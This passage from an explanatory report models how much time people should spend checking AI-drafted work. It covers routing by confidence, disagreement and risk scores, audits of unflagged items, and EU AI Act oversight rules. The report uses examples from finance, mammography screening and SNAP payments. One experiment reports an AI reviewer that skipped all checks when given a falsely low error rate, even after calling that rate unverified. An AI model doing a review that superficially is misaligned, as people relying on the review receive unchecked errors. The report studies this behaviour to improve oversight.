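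Factories have used a similar threshold for decades. Baudin (2017) describes the "tipping point" that the quality expert W. E. Deming proposed in 1986, which is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a bad one through. If the share of bad parts is higher than this ratio, the factory should inspect every part. Otherwise, it should inspect none. Deming's rule covers only full inspection or none, while Lijo's model also gives the best length for a partial check.

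### A better AI saves time but lets through as many errors

The table keeps the stakes the same and changes only the AI's error rate.

| Drafts with an error (*q*) | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Errors that escape, per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
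| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

An AI that is wrong 20% of the time and one that is wrong 1% of the time lead to the same number of escaped errors, because the reviewer stops checking once an undiscovered error is too unlikely to be worth looking for. That point depends on the stakes and on how fast she finds errors. The AI's error rate only affects how long she takes to reach it. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves her 2.3 × *k*, or about 11.5 minutes per draft, but the people who use the work see no improvement until the error rate drops below break-even and she stops checking altogether.

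Faster checking reduces the number of errors that escape. If the reviewer can find an error in 2.5 minutes instead of five, perhaps because each figure links to the right page of the filing, the break-even rate and the number of escaped errors both halve. At *q* = 5%, her best checking time also falls, from 8.9 minutes to 6.2. An organisation that wants fewer errors may therefore gain more from better links to sources than from a better AI. Both results are predictions of the model that Lijo hasn't tested on people.

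### What misplaced trust costs

A reviewer decides how long to check based on the error rate she expects. Suppose the AI gets 20% of drafts wrong but she thinks it gets 2% wrong. She checks each draft for 4.3 minutes instead of 15.8, and the share of drafts with errors she misses rises tenfold, to 8.5%. She saves about 12 minutes per draft, including time not spent on repairs, but the damage from the extra errors turns that saving into a net loss equivalent to 33.5 minutes per draft.

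In general, if she underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* but still checks a little, the loss per draft is

*k*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*).

Mistrust does much less harm. A reviewer who thinks a 2% error rate is 20% loses only seven minutes per draft to unnecessary checking. But her manager is more likely to notice those seven minutes than the 33.5, because unnecessary checking shows up on her timesheet, while a missed error may harm another department months later.

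A team needs evidence that the AI's error rate is below the break-even rate of 0.85% before it stops checking altogether. To be 95% confident of this, the team would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors, because an AI that gets exactly 0.85% of drafts wrong has a 5% chance of producing 352 correct ones in a row. Dividing three by the break-even rate gives approximately the number of drafts needed. At 15 minutes each, the audits would take 88 hours, and the result would apply only to the kind of task audited.

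The audits also have to be thorough. If the auditors find only 60% of errors, the team needs about 590 clean results instead of 352. Even an AI accurate enough to go unchecked can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 17% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row.

But 95% confidence may be too strict a standard. If the team only wants to minimise the average cost in this model, it can base its decision on the average of the error rates it considers possible. A team that began by thinking every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely could stop checking after 116 clean drafts. The remaining audits needed for 95% confidence are worth the time if the team has to convince a sceptical outsider, or if it would be hard to recover from being wrong.

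### Dividing 20 minutes between three tasks

Lijo's model covers one draft at a time, but most reviewers have several waiting and too little time. The following example extends the model, using invented stakes and keeping *k* = 5 and *R* = 10. A reviewer has to check an internal email, a client report and a table of drug doses.

| Task | *q* | *c*, in minutes | Minutes saved per minute, at the start | Best time, no limit | Best time, 20 minutes in all |
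|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 5% | 15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Client report | 5% | 600 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| Dosing table | 1% | 30,000 | 60 | 20.5 | 15.8 |

With no time limit, the reviewer would spend 29.3 minutes. With only 20, she should give each minute to whichever task it helps most. She starts with the dosing table, although it is the least likely to be wrong. After 11.6 minutes, another minute on it would save 5.9 minutes, the same as the first minute on the client report. She then spends 4.2 more minutes on each of the two and never checks the email.

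When her time runs out, another minute on either task would save about 2.5 minutes. Whenever the last minute saves the same amount on every task that gets any time, moving a minute from one to another can't help. Her manager can also see from the 2.5 that she is short of time, since each added minute of review would save more than a minute until that number fell to one.

If she gave ten minutes each to the report and the table, the expected time lost would be 19 minutes higher, even though she would miss fewer errors in total. A team that scores reviewers by how many errors they catch would reward the wrong division of her time.

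How much checking time should rise with the stakes depends on how quickly the returns from checking diminish. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) considers companies that use AI to estimate quantities such as survey answers and pay people to label a sample to correct the estimates. If a company knew how reliable the AI was on each task, it should assign labels in proportion to the square root of the task's importance times its difficulty, divided by the cost of a label. A task a hundred times as important would get ten times as many labels. In the search model, raising *c* − *R* a hundredfold adds 23 minutes, however long the check was before. In both cases, giving every task an equal share works well only if the tasks are similar.

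A reviewer may also find errors that she can't repair. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore rank AI answers by a score. They multiply the risk of an error by how easily someone can correct it and how much it matters, then divide by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, when only 144 could be reviewed. Nearly all the answers selected for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by the score. But the evidence was enough to correct about 43 of the errors selected by risk alone, compared with about 102 of those selected by the score.

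Despite this gain, the second queue left more serious errors unreviewed on average. In the run that Park and colleagues broke down by type, it included none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applies. The test gave no credit for withholding an answer or passing it to an expert, though that is often the right response to an error the reviewer can't fix. The ratings for how easy each type of error is to repair were also assumptions, not measurements of reviewers. A reviewer who notices an error in a dosing table but can't fix it should stop the table from going out, which is worth as much as a correction.

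### Do reviewers respond to the stakes?

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked AI-drafted briefs, each containing nine figures from three companies' filings, and could look up one line of a filing at a time. Some briefs had one planted error. In the prompt, each lookup counted as three minutes and each error that got through as ten hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs had an error. This threshold is Deming's tipping point.

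When the prompt gave the true error rate, Claude made more lookups on average as the rate rose, but in 96% of the 120 reviews it looked up either none or all of the nine figures. It checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews at a 2% error rate, everything in 54% at 5%, and everything in all reviews at 10% or higher. In another part of the experiment, a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, so at a 5% error rate one lookup would have saved about four minutes per draft compared with checking nothing or everything.

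In the test of misplaced trust, the true error rate was 30%, but the prompt gave it as 3%. Claude made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when the prompt was accurate. Understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of losses from errors that got through. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, Claude called the 3% unverified but still checked nothing. Claude corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, unlike the physicians who read a source and still accepted a wrong answer.

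The experiment covers one model whose prompt stated its costs, so it is weak evidence of how people behave. The AI that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them. At these stakes, about 67 clean audits would have been enough to justify skipping the review.

People also seem to check in whole passes. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) had ten students inspect circuit boards while varying how common faults were and what mistakes cost. The students stopped after one or two complete scans, which was the best policy according to the researchers' model. But when they were looking for a single fault, only the type of fault affected when they stopped, not the fault rate or the costs. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance*, ten people doing a more complex inspection considered probabilities and costs when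 deciding what to reject, but often used simpler rules. A manager who wants more time spent on high-stakes work should probably specify the time, since telling reviewers what is at stake may not be enough.

A reviewer can also check too little because the stakes are lower for her than for her employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to use AI and how hard to check it, based on what she stands to gain or lose. Suppose the fund loses 600 minutes to an escaped error but the analyst loses only 60. Her personal break-even rate is 5/50, or 10%, so if the AI is wrong in 5% of drafts, she does best by not checking at all, even if she is unbiased and judges the AI accurately. Huang and colleagues also show that a tiny difference in ability can switch a worker from doing the task by hand to handing it over unchecked, so a manager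 may get no warning before checking stops. Stronger incentives don't reliably help in their model and can make the results worse for the employer.

### Where the model is too simple

The model allows only one error per draft. *A Poisson Fishing Model* (Ferguson, 1994) reviews work on a similar problem, in which someone fishing has to decide when to go home. If errors are independent, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution, the best plan is to search for a fixed time, however many errors the reviewer finds. The formula for the best time then still works, with *q* as the expected number of errors per draft. A long report that averages two errors, each causing a loss of 600 minutes, deserves 27 minutes of checking. If the reviewer knows exactly how many errors there are, she should stop after finding a certain number, which is a good reason not to tell reviewers how many errors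 a test contains.

Errors may also cluster, so finding one can be a reason to check for longer. Suppose that nine-tenths of the fund's briefs average 0.02 errors each, and the rest, about companies with confusing accounts, average 0.32. The overall average is 0.05. If the analyst finds an error in the first minute, the brief is probably from the second group, and the expected number of remaining errors rises to about 0.21. She should then plan on another 16 minutes instead of stopping after nine in total, even if finding the error makes her feel that she has done her job.

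Teams rarely know the error rate, but they can estimate it by auditing a sample, or by having two people check the same drafts independently and applying Polya's formula, which Klazar (2025) justifies mathematically in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. Either method will miss errors that are hard to prove. *One note in three* (2026) examined clinical notes written by three AI systems and passed each suspected error to a panel. The panel confirmed 32% of suspected wrong doses and measurements, which anyone can compare with the transcript. For categories that require judgment, including omissions, the confirmed share was only a fifth to a seventh as large. Some of the rejected suspicions were no doubt wrong, but a measured error rate may still reflect mostly the errors that are easy to verify, which would lead a team that uses it to check too little for the others.

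Checking also has benefits that the model leaves out. According to *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), a review can correct the current output, give the reviewer practice, and provide feedback that improves the AI. The review that most improves the current output may not be the one from which the reviewer or the AI learns most. A team that stops checking when the error rate falls below break-even also has no way to notice if the rate rises again, so it should keep auditing a few drafts.

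The exponential detection curve is the most important assumption, and research on factory inspection gives it limited support. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* reports seven studies in which working speed affected accuracy in similar ways whatever the product, and theoretical models explained part of the effect. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) considered the exponential curve fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for some others, and derived a condition for dividing effort that works with any curve. When Lijo tried curves of other shapes, the number of escaped errors no longer stayed constant as the AI improved. Even with those curves, underestimating the error rate never led to more checking or fewer escaped errors.

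The analyst might work down a list of ten figures instead of searching at random. If she takes 1.5 minutes to look up each figure and catches any error she reaches, every minute of checking is equally useful until she finishes, and further checking is useless. She should look up all ten if the error rate is above 15/590, or about 2.5%, and none if it is lower. A better AI can then lead to more escaped errors. If the rate falls from 3% to 2%, she goes from checking everything and missing nothing to checking nothing and letting through an error in one brief in 50. The average total is still lower, at 12 minutes per brief instead of 15.3, but the committee would be right to think that quality had got worse.

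The claim that a better AI doesn't improve quality applies only to errors the reviewer can find. If 30% of errors are of a kind the reviewer never notices, the share of drafts with an escaped error is 0.85% plus 30% of the AI's error rate, *q*. Lowering *q* from 20% to 5% then reduces that share from 6.8% to 2.3%.

### Harms without a price

For the client report, a rough estimate of the stakes is good enough. Doubling *c* adds only about 3.5 minutes to the best checking time, and someone who sets *c* − *R* at half its true value loses about 1.5 minutes per draft. A team that can't estimate the stakes can work out how high they would have to be to change its decision. Lijo does this for the consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities. Those who had an introduction to prompting saved 11.5 minutes on average but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often than consultants without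 GPT-4. Using it therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than 11.5/0.245, or about 47, minutes to put right, and few companies could undo a bad investment recommendation that quickly.

The 30,000 minutes in the example are only an assumption, since a wrong dose can kill a patient and no amount of time can undo that. The model also minimises an average, which makes sense for a fund that can spread ten-hour losses over hundreds of briefs, but a patient gets only one dose and gains nothing from the time the reviewer saves.

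Manufacturers of critical parts often set a limit on defects instead. According to *An empirical study on the effect of arrangement on performance*, they may require few or no defects, inspect every item, and sometimes inspect it again because inspectors make mistakes. A hospital could similarly decide that at most one dosing table in 10,000 may contain an error the reviewer missed. If the AI gets 1% of tables wrong, the reviewer needs 5 × ln(0.01/0.0001), or about 23 minutes.

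Setting a limit still implies a value for preventing an error, because the same 23 minutes would be best if preventing one escaped error were worth about 830 hours. But doctors and patients can discuss a limit more easily than that value. The limit also shows when checking can't be enough. If the reviewer has a 30% blind spot, at least 0.3% of the tables will contain an escaped error however long she looks, which is 30 times the limit. A second reviewer with a separate blind spot of the same size would reduce that to 0.09%, still nine times the limit. The hospital would need a different kind of safeguard, such as software that rejects doses outside a safe range, or it should not use the AI for that table.

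The reviewer also has to apply the limit before she divides her time. If she has 20 minutes and the dosing table needs 23, she should postpone the client report and ask for three more minutes rather than settle for the best compromise.

### When the next minute should go to a second person

A second reviewer is worth adding when the first has found most of the errors she can, but the ones she can't find are still serious. The table applies this to the client report and the dosing table, with no time limit. It uses the invented figures from the earlier comparison, with independent 30% blind spots and a *k* of five minutes for each reviewer.

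| | Client report | Dosing table |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer's best checking time | 7.1 minutes | 18.7 minutes |
| Drafts in which an error remains | 2.3% | 0.32% |
| Minutes the second reviewer saves per minute, at the start | 1.9 | 13.3 |
| Second reviewer's best checking time | 3.3 minutes | 12.9 minutes |
| Longest preparation worth paying for | 1.4 minutes | 49 minutes |

When the first reviewer stops, another minute of her time would save only a minute, so the second reviewer's time is worth more in both cases. But he first has to learn what the document is for. For the client report, a second review is worthwhile only if that takes him less than a minute and a half, so the fund should use him only if he already knows the material. For the dosing table, a second review would be worthwhile even if the hospital spent most of an hour preparing him.

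A reviewer who already knows the material needs less preparation but may overlook more. Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* describes research that compared 4,767 US Food and Drug Administration inspections of medical device plants with later product recalls. When the investigator had never inspected the plant before, a good result predicted a 31% lower risk of a recall than a bad one. From the investigator's second visit onward, the results no longer predicted recalls. Investigators may overlook more in a familiar plant, but plants may also learn what a particular investigator looks for, and the study can't separate the two. A hospital that reviews the same dosing table every month could occasionally change the second reviewer, since the errors a new person might find would justify even half an hour of preparation.

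## How can reviewers find the items most likely to be wrong?

The fund can use stakes to decide which kinds of work deserve the most time, but its hundred briefs all have the same stakes. After the analyst's check, eight of them still contain an error. If the colleague only has time for 20 briefs and picks them at random, they will include fewer than two of the eight on average. If he knew which briefs contained errors, he would need to open only eight.

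Engineers call using such a guide "routing". The team scores each item for how likely it is to be wrong, sets a threshold, and sends every item at or above it to a person, or to a second person if someone has already checked it. The threshold often depends on staffing. If the colleague has five hours and each brief takes him 15 minutes, he can check 20, so the threshold is the score of the twentieth-riskiest brief.

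### When to hand an item over

Selective prediction is one of two forms of routing that machine-learning researchers study. A model uses a score to keep the items it is likely to get right and leaves the rest to a person. Its coverage is the share of items it keeps. The error rate among the kept items should fall as coverage falls. If it doesn't, the score is useless for routing.

Learning to defer also takes into account that the person may be wrong. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is wrong on a particular item, and *h* the chance that the item will still be wrong after a person has dealt with it. If the person needs *V* minutes and an escaped error costs *c* minutes, handing the item over is worthwhile when

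*a* − *h* > *V*/*c*.

If a review takes 15 minutes and an error wastes ten hours, the review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of error by more than 2.5 percentage points. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of misreading a company's confusing accounts, and a colleague's review would reduce that to 8%. He should review the brief. But if the question is whether a lawsuit matters to investors, the AI might be wrong 30% of the time, and his review might reduce that only to 29%. Selective prediction would send him the lawsuit first because the AI is less reliable there, but the question should go to a lawyer. Park and colleagues' score also helps, because it favours errors that a reviewer can repair.

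A team can't observe *a* or *h* for a single item, so it has to estimate them from signals such as the AI's confidence, disagreement between systems, or a separate risk score.

### The AI's own confidence

The easiest way to find likely errors is to ask the AI how sure it is, or to have it do the task several times and see whether the answer changes. This can catch guesses. For example, if the AI reads the revenue in a blurred scan of a filing as $4.2 billion once and $4.7 billion the next time, a reviewer should check the filing.

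This method fails on confident errors. An AI that takes revenue from the wrong column of a filing may report high confidence and give the same answer every time, because the number it copied is real. When Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat its code reviews, its verdicts never changed, even though it accepted nearly half of the wrong patches at that setting. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much with these errors. If 12 of 20 errors come from hesitant guesses and eight from confident misreadings, a lower threshold soon catches the 12, but lowering it further mostly sends the colleague sound briefs.

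### Disagreement between systems

Comparing two systems' answers can expose a confident error if only one of them makes it. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a system that fills in tables from published prostate cancer trials, with 133 columns per trial. Two AI agents extract every value separately. One receives the whole publication, including images of its pages, while the other searches the text and reads only the pages it retrieves. Both run the same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, so they differ mainly in their input. A third agent extracts the values again before choosing between the first two agents' values, and a verifier reads the cited page and produces its own answer. The system sends a cell to a person if the first two agents disagree or the verifier can't reproduce the value.

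This method flagged 15.6% of the cells, which held 40% of the errors. Correcting those errors raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing a random sample of the same size would have raised it to 93.0%. But one of the agents working alone was slightly more accurate than the full system before correction, at 92.3%, and random review would have raised that to 93.5%. The full system with flagged review therefore beats the single agent with random review by 1.75 points.

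Even that assumes the reviewer corrects every error in the flagged cells. If she corrected 60%, the full system would reach about 93.8% and the single agent with random review 93.0%. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, scored the answers against values recorded by clinicians, and the test covered only one disease.

The published figures also show where the flags failed. The table divides the 8.3 points that separate the system from perfect accuracy.

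| Cells | Share of all cells | Points of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agents disagreed, or verifier couldn't reproduce the value | 15.6% | 3.5 |
| Both agents left the cell empty | 47.8% | 2.8 |
| Both agents gave the same value | 36.6% | 2.0 |

More than a third of the loss was in cells that both agents had left empty, which again suggests that omissions are hard to catch. The two points in the last row are confident errors, where both agents agreed and the verifier reproduced the value from the cited page, but the cell was still wrong. In terms of selective prediction, the system kept 84% of the cells by leaving them unflagged. About 7.5% of those contained an error, compared with 10.5% of the whole table, which is an improvement but not enough to treat the unflagged cells as checked.

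Agents built on different models might share fewer errors than these two did, though models from different developers also often choose the same wrong answer.

Disagreement is a reason to check a cell, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong. About 73% of the flagged cells were correct. When Ahuja and colleagues tried dropping every value the verifier couldn't reproduce, 53% of the dropped values were correct.

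### A separate risk score

A team can also train a separate model on past cases to score each item by how likely it is to contain an error. The largest trial of using a model's score to assign reviewers is MASAI, in the Swedish breast-screening programme. The AI in this trial scored each mammogram for the risk of cancer but didn't write anything for people to check. The score determined how many radiologists read the mammogram.

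The trial randomly assigned women to this arrangement or to the usual reading by two radiologists, and its main analysis covers 105,915 of them. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The maker had calibrated the scores so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score, but only 7.2% in the trial scored 10. Before a team plans its staffing around a supplier's threshold, it should test the threshold on its own cases.

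The first four rows of the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the rest come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
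|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women passed) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval: 9% to 51%). The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect but that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Because that range includes both decreases and increases, the trial doesn't show that the AI reduced interval cancers.

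The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without). If all 76 would otherwise have appeared within two years, that gap should have been much larger. Many of the 76 might have surfaced at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive form of early, non-invasive cancer, which is somewhat reassuring. Chance may also have affected both differences.

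It is also unclear how much of this was due to routing. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI marked suspicious areas on the image, and radiologists were told to switch these marks on after their own reading. They also saw the risk score of every mammogram and were told to recall women in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Routing explains the saved readings, because it removed the second radiologist from most cases. Routing alone seems less likely to explain the additional cancers found, which were probably due mostly to the marks and visible scores. To separate the effects, a trial would need a third group with the same routing but the marks and scores hidden.

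### Where the risk score fails

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports interim results for about 40,000 women in the AI group. Cancers were heavily concentrated among the mammograms with high scores. Radiologists found one cancer for every 14 mammograms with a score of 10, one for every 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and one for about every 5,000 with a lower score. A second reading of the low-scoring mammograms would therefore have found very few cancers for the time it took.

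Of the cancers found, 85% had a score of 10. This overstates how well the score identifies cancers, because radiologists had seen the score and almost all the mammograms that got a second reader had a score of 10. A cancer that the AI scored low and the radiologist missed isn't counted.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a cleaner test in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*. They ran the same AI on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms that pairs of radiologists had read years earlier without it.

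| Share with a score of 10 | Version used in MASAI | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers the radiologists found | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| 200 interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |

The score was much better at picking out cancers that people had found than those they had missed, and the update improved it only on the cancers they had found. Some interval cancers had no visible signs at screening, so no score could have caught them all. Still, a team that tested the new version only on errors its reviewers had already caught would conclude that routing had improved, even though it was no better at finding the errors they had missed. Results were similar in an earlier Norwegian analysis, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, where the score picked out 92.7% of the cancers people had found and 40.0% of those they had missed.

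An update can also move individual cases across the threshold. In Larsen and colleagues' data, 23 interval cancers rose to a score of 10 with the new version and 24 dropped below 10. The total number scoring 10 hardly changed, but 47 of the 200 women would have had a different number of readers.

MASAI used the score mainly to remove readings, while another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used one to add them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a conference of radiologists even if both original readers had passed it. This directs attention to cancers that both readers may have missed, but it takes a lot of work. Among the Norwegian mammograms with a score of 10 in which radiologists had found no cancer, only about one in 126 preceded an interval cancer.

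### Knowing where to look

A risk score shows which cases are likely to contain an error, but not what the error is. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated how much that matters for SNAP, the programme that helps low-income American households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. States can have experienced staff check cases before paying, but don't have enough staff to check every case.

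The simulation compares three ways to direct those checks. In the first, a statistical model ranks households by risk, and the reviewer searches selected parts of each file, such as earned income. In the second, a language model reads the file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match the pay stub. In the third, which combines the two, reviewers check the flagged discrepancies first, starting with the riskiest households, and then search files without flags.

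Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above the 6% threshold, the combination brought 26 below it, the risk model 25, and flags alone 19. Where both the risk model and the combination succeeded, the risk model typically took about seven times as much staff time. Flags alone fell short in states such as Massachusetts because a language model can only check what is in the file. If an applicant never mentioned a second job, the documents can all be consistent and still be wrong.

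The sevenfold difference depends heavily on the assumptions, because no AI read any files. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a flag takes five minutes to check, that 80% of flags are real, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real ones. The simulation also assumed that searching one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. An hour spent on flags corrects 7.7 errors, while an hour of searching corrects about three, even if every part searched contains an error. This gap also explains why the risk model cost three times as much even when it identified exactly which households had errors.

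The ten minutes may be too long. In a case study that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced caseworkers checked both earned and unearned income in less than five minutes, while the simulation allows 20. Halving the search time in the simulation halved the cost ratio to 3.5, so at the caseworkers' pace it might fall below two, although such quick checks may also find fewer errors. The combination stayed cheaper in most states under every assumption tested, so it is worth a pilot, but the size of the saving is a guess until someone measures how well an AI finds errors in real files.

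### Checking what nothing flagged

Every signal described here leaves some errors unflagged. A team that reviews only flagged items won't see those errors, and its records will show that the routing missed nothing. The team therefore also has to check a random sample of the unflagged items.

Suppose the fund produces 2,000 briefs in a year. Its routing flags 300, and the colleague finds errors in 80 of those. To estimate how many the routing missed, he checks 170 of the other 1,700, chosen at random. He finds errors in four, which suggests that about 40 of the 1,700 contain errors. The routing would then have caught 80 of about 120 briefs with errors, or about two-thirds.

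But four errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 100 errors among the unflagged briefs, so the routing may have caught anywhere from 44% to 88% of all errors. Halving that range would take about four times as many audits. The 170 audits are still useful, because if the routing had caught only a tenth of the errors, they would almost certainly have turned up many more than four. If the colleague misses some errors, these estimates of the remaining errors are too low.

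The colleague should also be unable to tell which briefs are from the sample. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so he may read a batch less carefully if he knows it is unflagged. Mixing the 170 sampled briefs with the 300 flagged ones would avoid this.

When errors are very rare, a small audit will probably miss them all. Among the 80,136 Norwegian mammograms that the older version scored from 1 to 7, 93 had a cancer that radiologists found at the time or that appeared within two years. A random sample of 100 would have had an 11% chance of including at least one of these, and a 95% chance would have required a sample of about 2,580. Breast screening programs can also learn about missed cancers from registries, because most dangerous cancers eventually cause symptoms and are recorded there. A wrong revenue figure may never be noticed, so the fund has to rely more on audits.

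SNAP has had such an audit for years. Every month, states draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information, so they can discover a job that nobody reported. The same sample supplies the training data for the risk model. A model trained only on cases that an earlier model had flagged would learn little about the kinds of error the earlier model had overlooked.

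### What reviews teach

Reviewing can also improve later drafts. In EviSearch, when a correction reveals a misunderstanding of what a column means, it leads to a change in the written notes that the agents read. Several rounds of revising the column definitions and notes raised accuracy before review from 89.9% to 91.7%. This 1.8-point gain is smaller than the 3.5 points gained by correcting the flagged cells, but it carries over to later tables, while those corrections improve only the table being reviewed. A simulated user made the revisions instead of clinicians, so the gain in practice may differ.

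People may also learn to work better with an AI over time, as Hernström and colleagues suggest MASAI's radiologists did during the trial. The published counts fit this idea, with the AI group having 20% more cancers detected among the first 80,000 women and about 57% more among the roughly 26,000 who came later. But the later figure is based on only 94 cancers against 59, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two periods.

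*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* works out where to direct reviews when they can improve both the reviewer and the AI. It uses an invented workflow with three stages, each with its own AI and its own specialist, and a case succeeds only if all three stages are right. At the start, each AI is wrong 40% of the time, and each specialist corrects 40% of the errors they review. Four cases arrive each period, but there is time for only one review. A review sometimes improves the specialist, and a successful correction usually improves the AI.

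Over 30 periods, choosing each review based on the results of earlier ones produced 10.85% more output, after review costs, than choosing stages at random. A simple rule achieved nearly all of this gain by selecting the stage where the AI was least accurate and breaking ties in favor of the stage with the better specialist. Most of the benefit came from the AI's improvement. When only people could learn in the model, adapting reviews to their progress added almost nothing over the best fixed schedule.

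These results are calculations, and nobody has tried the rule in a real organisation. To use it, a team would also need to know how accurate the AI currently is at each stage, which the model assumes is known. The rule stops nearly all review once every AI has reached its best level, because the model assumes that an AI never gets worse. A real AI can get worse when its supplier replaces it with a new version.

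## What do laws and professional rules require, and who answers for a missed error?

The pension fund can choose which of its briefs get a second check. In other organisations, a law or professional rule requires one person, or occasionally two, to check the work. These requirements also affect who answers for an error that everyone missed.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in critical areas of education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). A system used to write a brief on a supermarket chain would almost certainly not be on the list.

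Under Article 14 of the Act, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider, which is the company that puts the system on the market, can build safeguards into it, specify measures for the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"), or do both. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

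- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it.

The Act requires awareness of automation bias but sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. Awareness may not help much, since even physicians trained to question AI did worse when its advice was wrong.

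The deployer has duties too. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The article doesn't list time among these requirements, though a regulator could reasonably count it as support.

How to prove that oversight is effective is less clear. The position paper on compliance testing describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button and that its overseers took a course. But to find out whether overseers would notice wrong outputs, testers have to show them some, as airports do when they test screeners with planted weapons.

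None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
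| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

A private company that installs a system in November 2027 and never changes its design significantly could therefore avoid the duties indefinitely.

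### Rules that require two people

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 requires a second person to check the result, but only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. That exception could remove that second check from some of the most serious cases, since a wrong match by the police can lead to an arrest.

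The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, allow one of the two people to be the system's operator and both to work for the same organisation, according to a passage reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The word "separately" suggests two independent checks, but the paragraph doesn't expressly prevent the second person from learning the first one's verdict.

Because both people must confirm a match, the rule reduces wrongful identifications but also causes more correct matches to be rejected. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of false matches pass both checks, but nearly 10% of true matches fail. The rule doesn't address matches the software missed, because nobody has to check those faces.

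Banks have required two people for much longer. Under the maker-checker principle, one employee enters a payment and another must approve it before the money leaves. The American military's two-person rule keeps anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon.

| Rule | What it mainly guards against |
|---|---|
| AI Act, paragraph 5 | Error |
| Maker-checker in banks | Fraud and error |
| Two-person rule for nuclear weapons | Sabotage and unauthorised use, but also error |
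| Nurses' double-check | Error |

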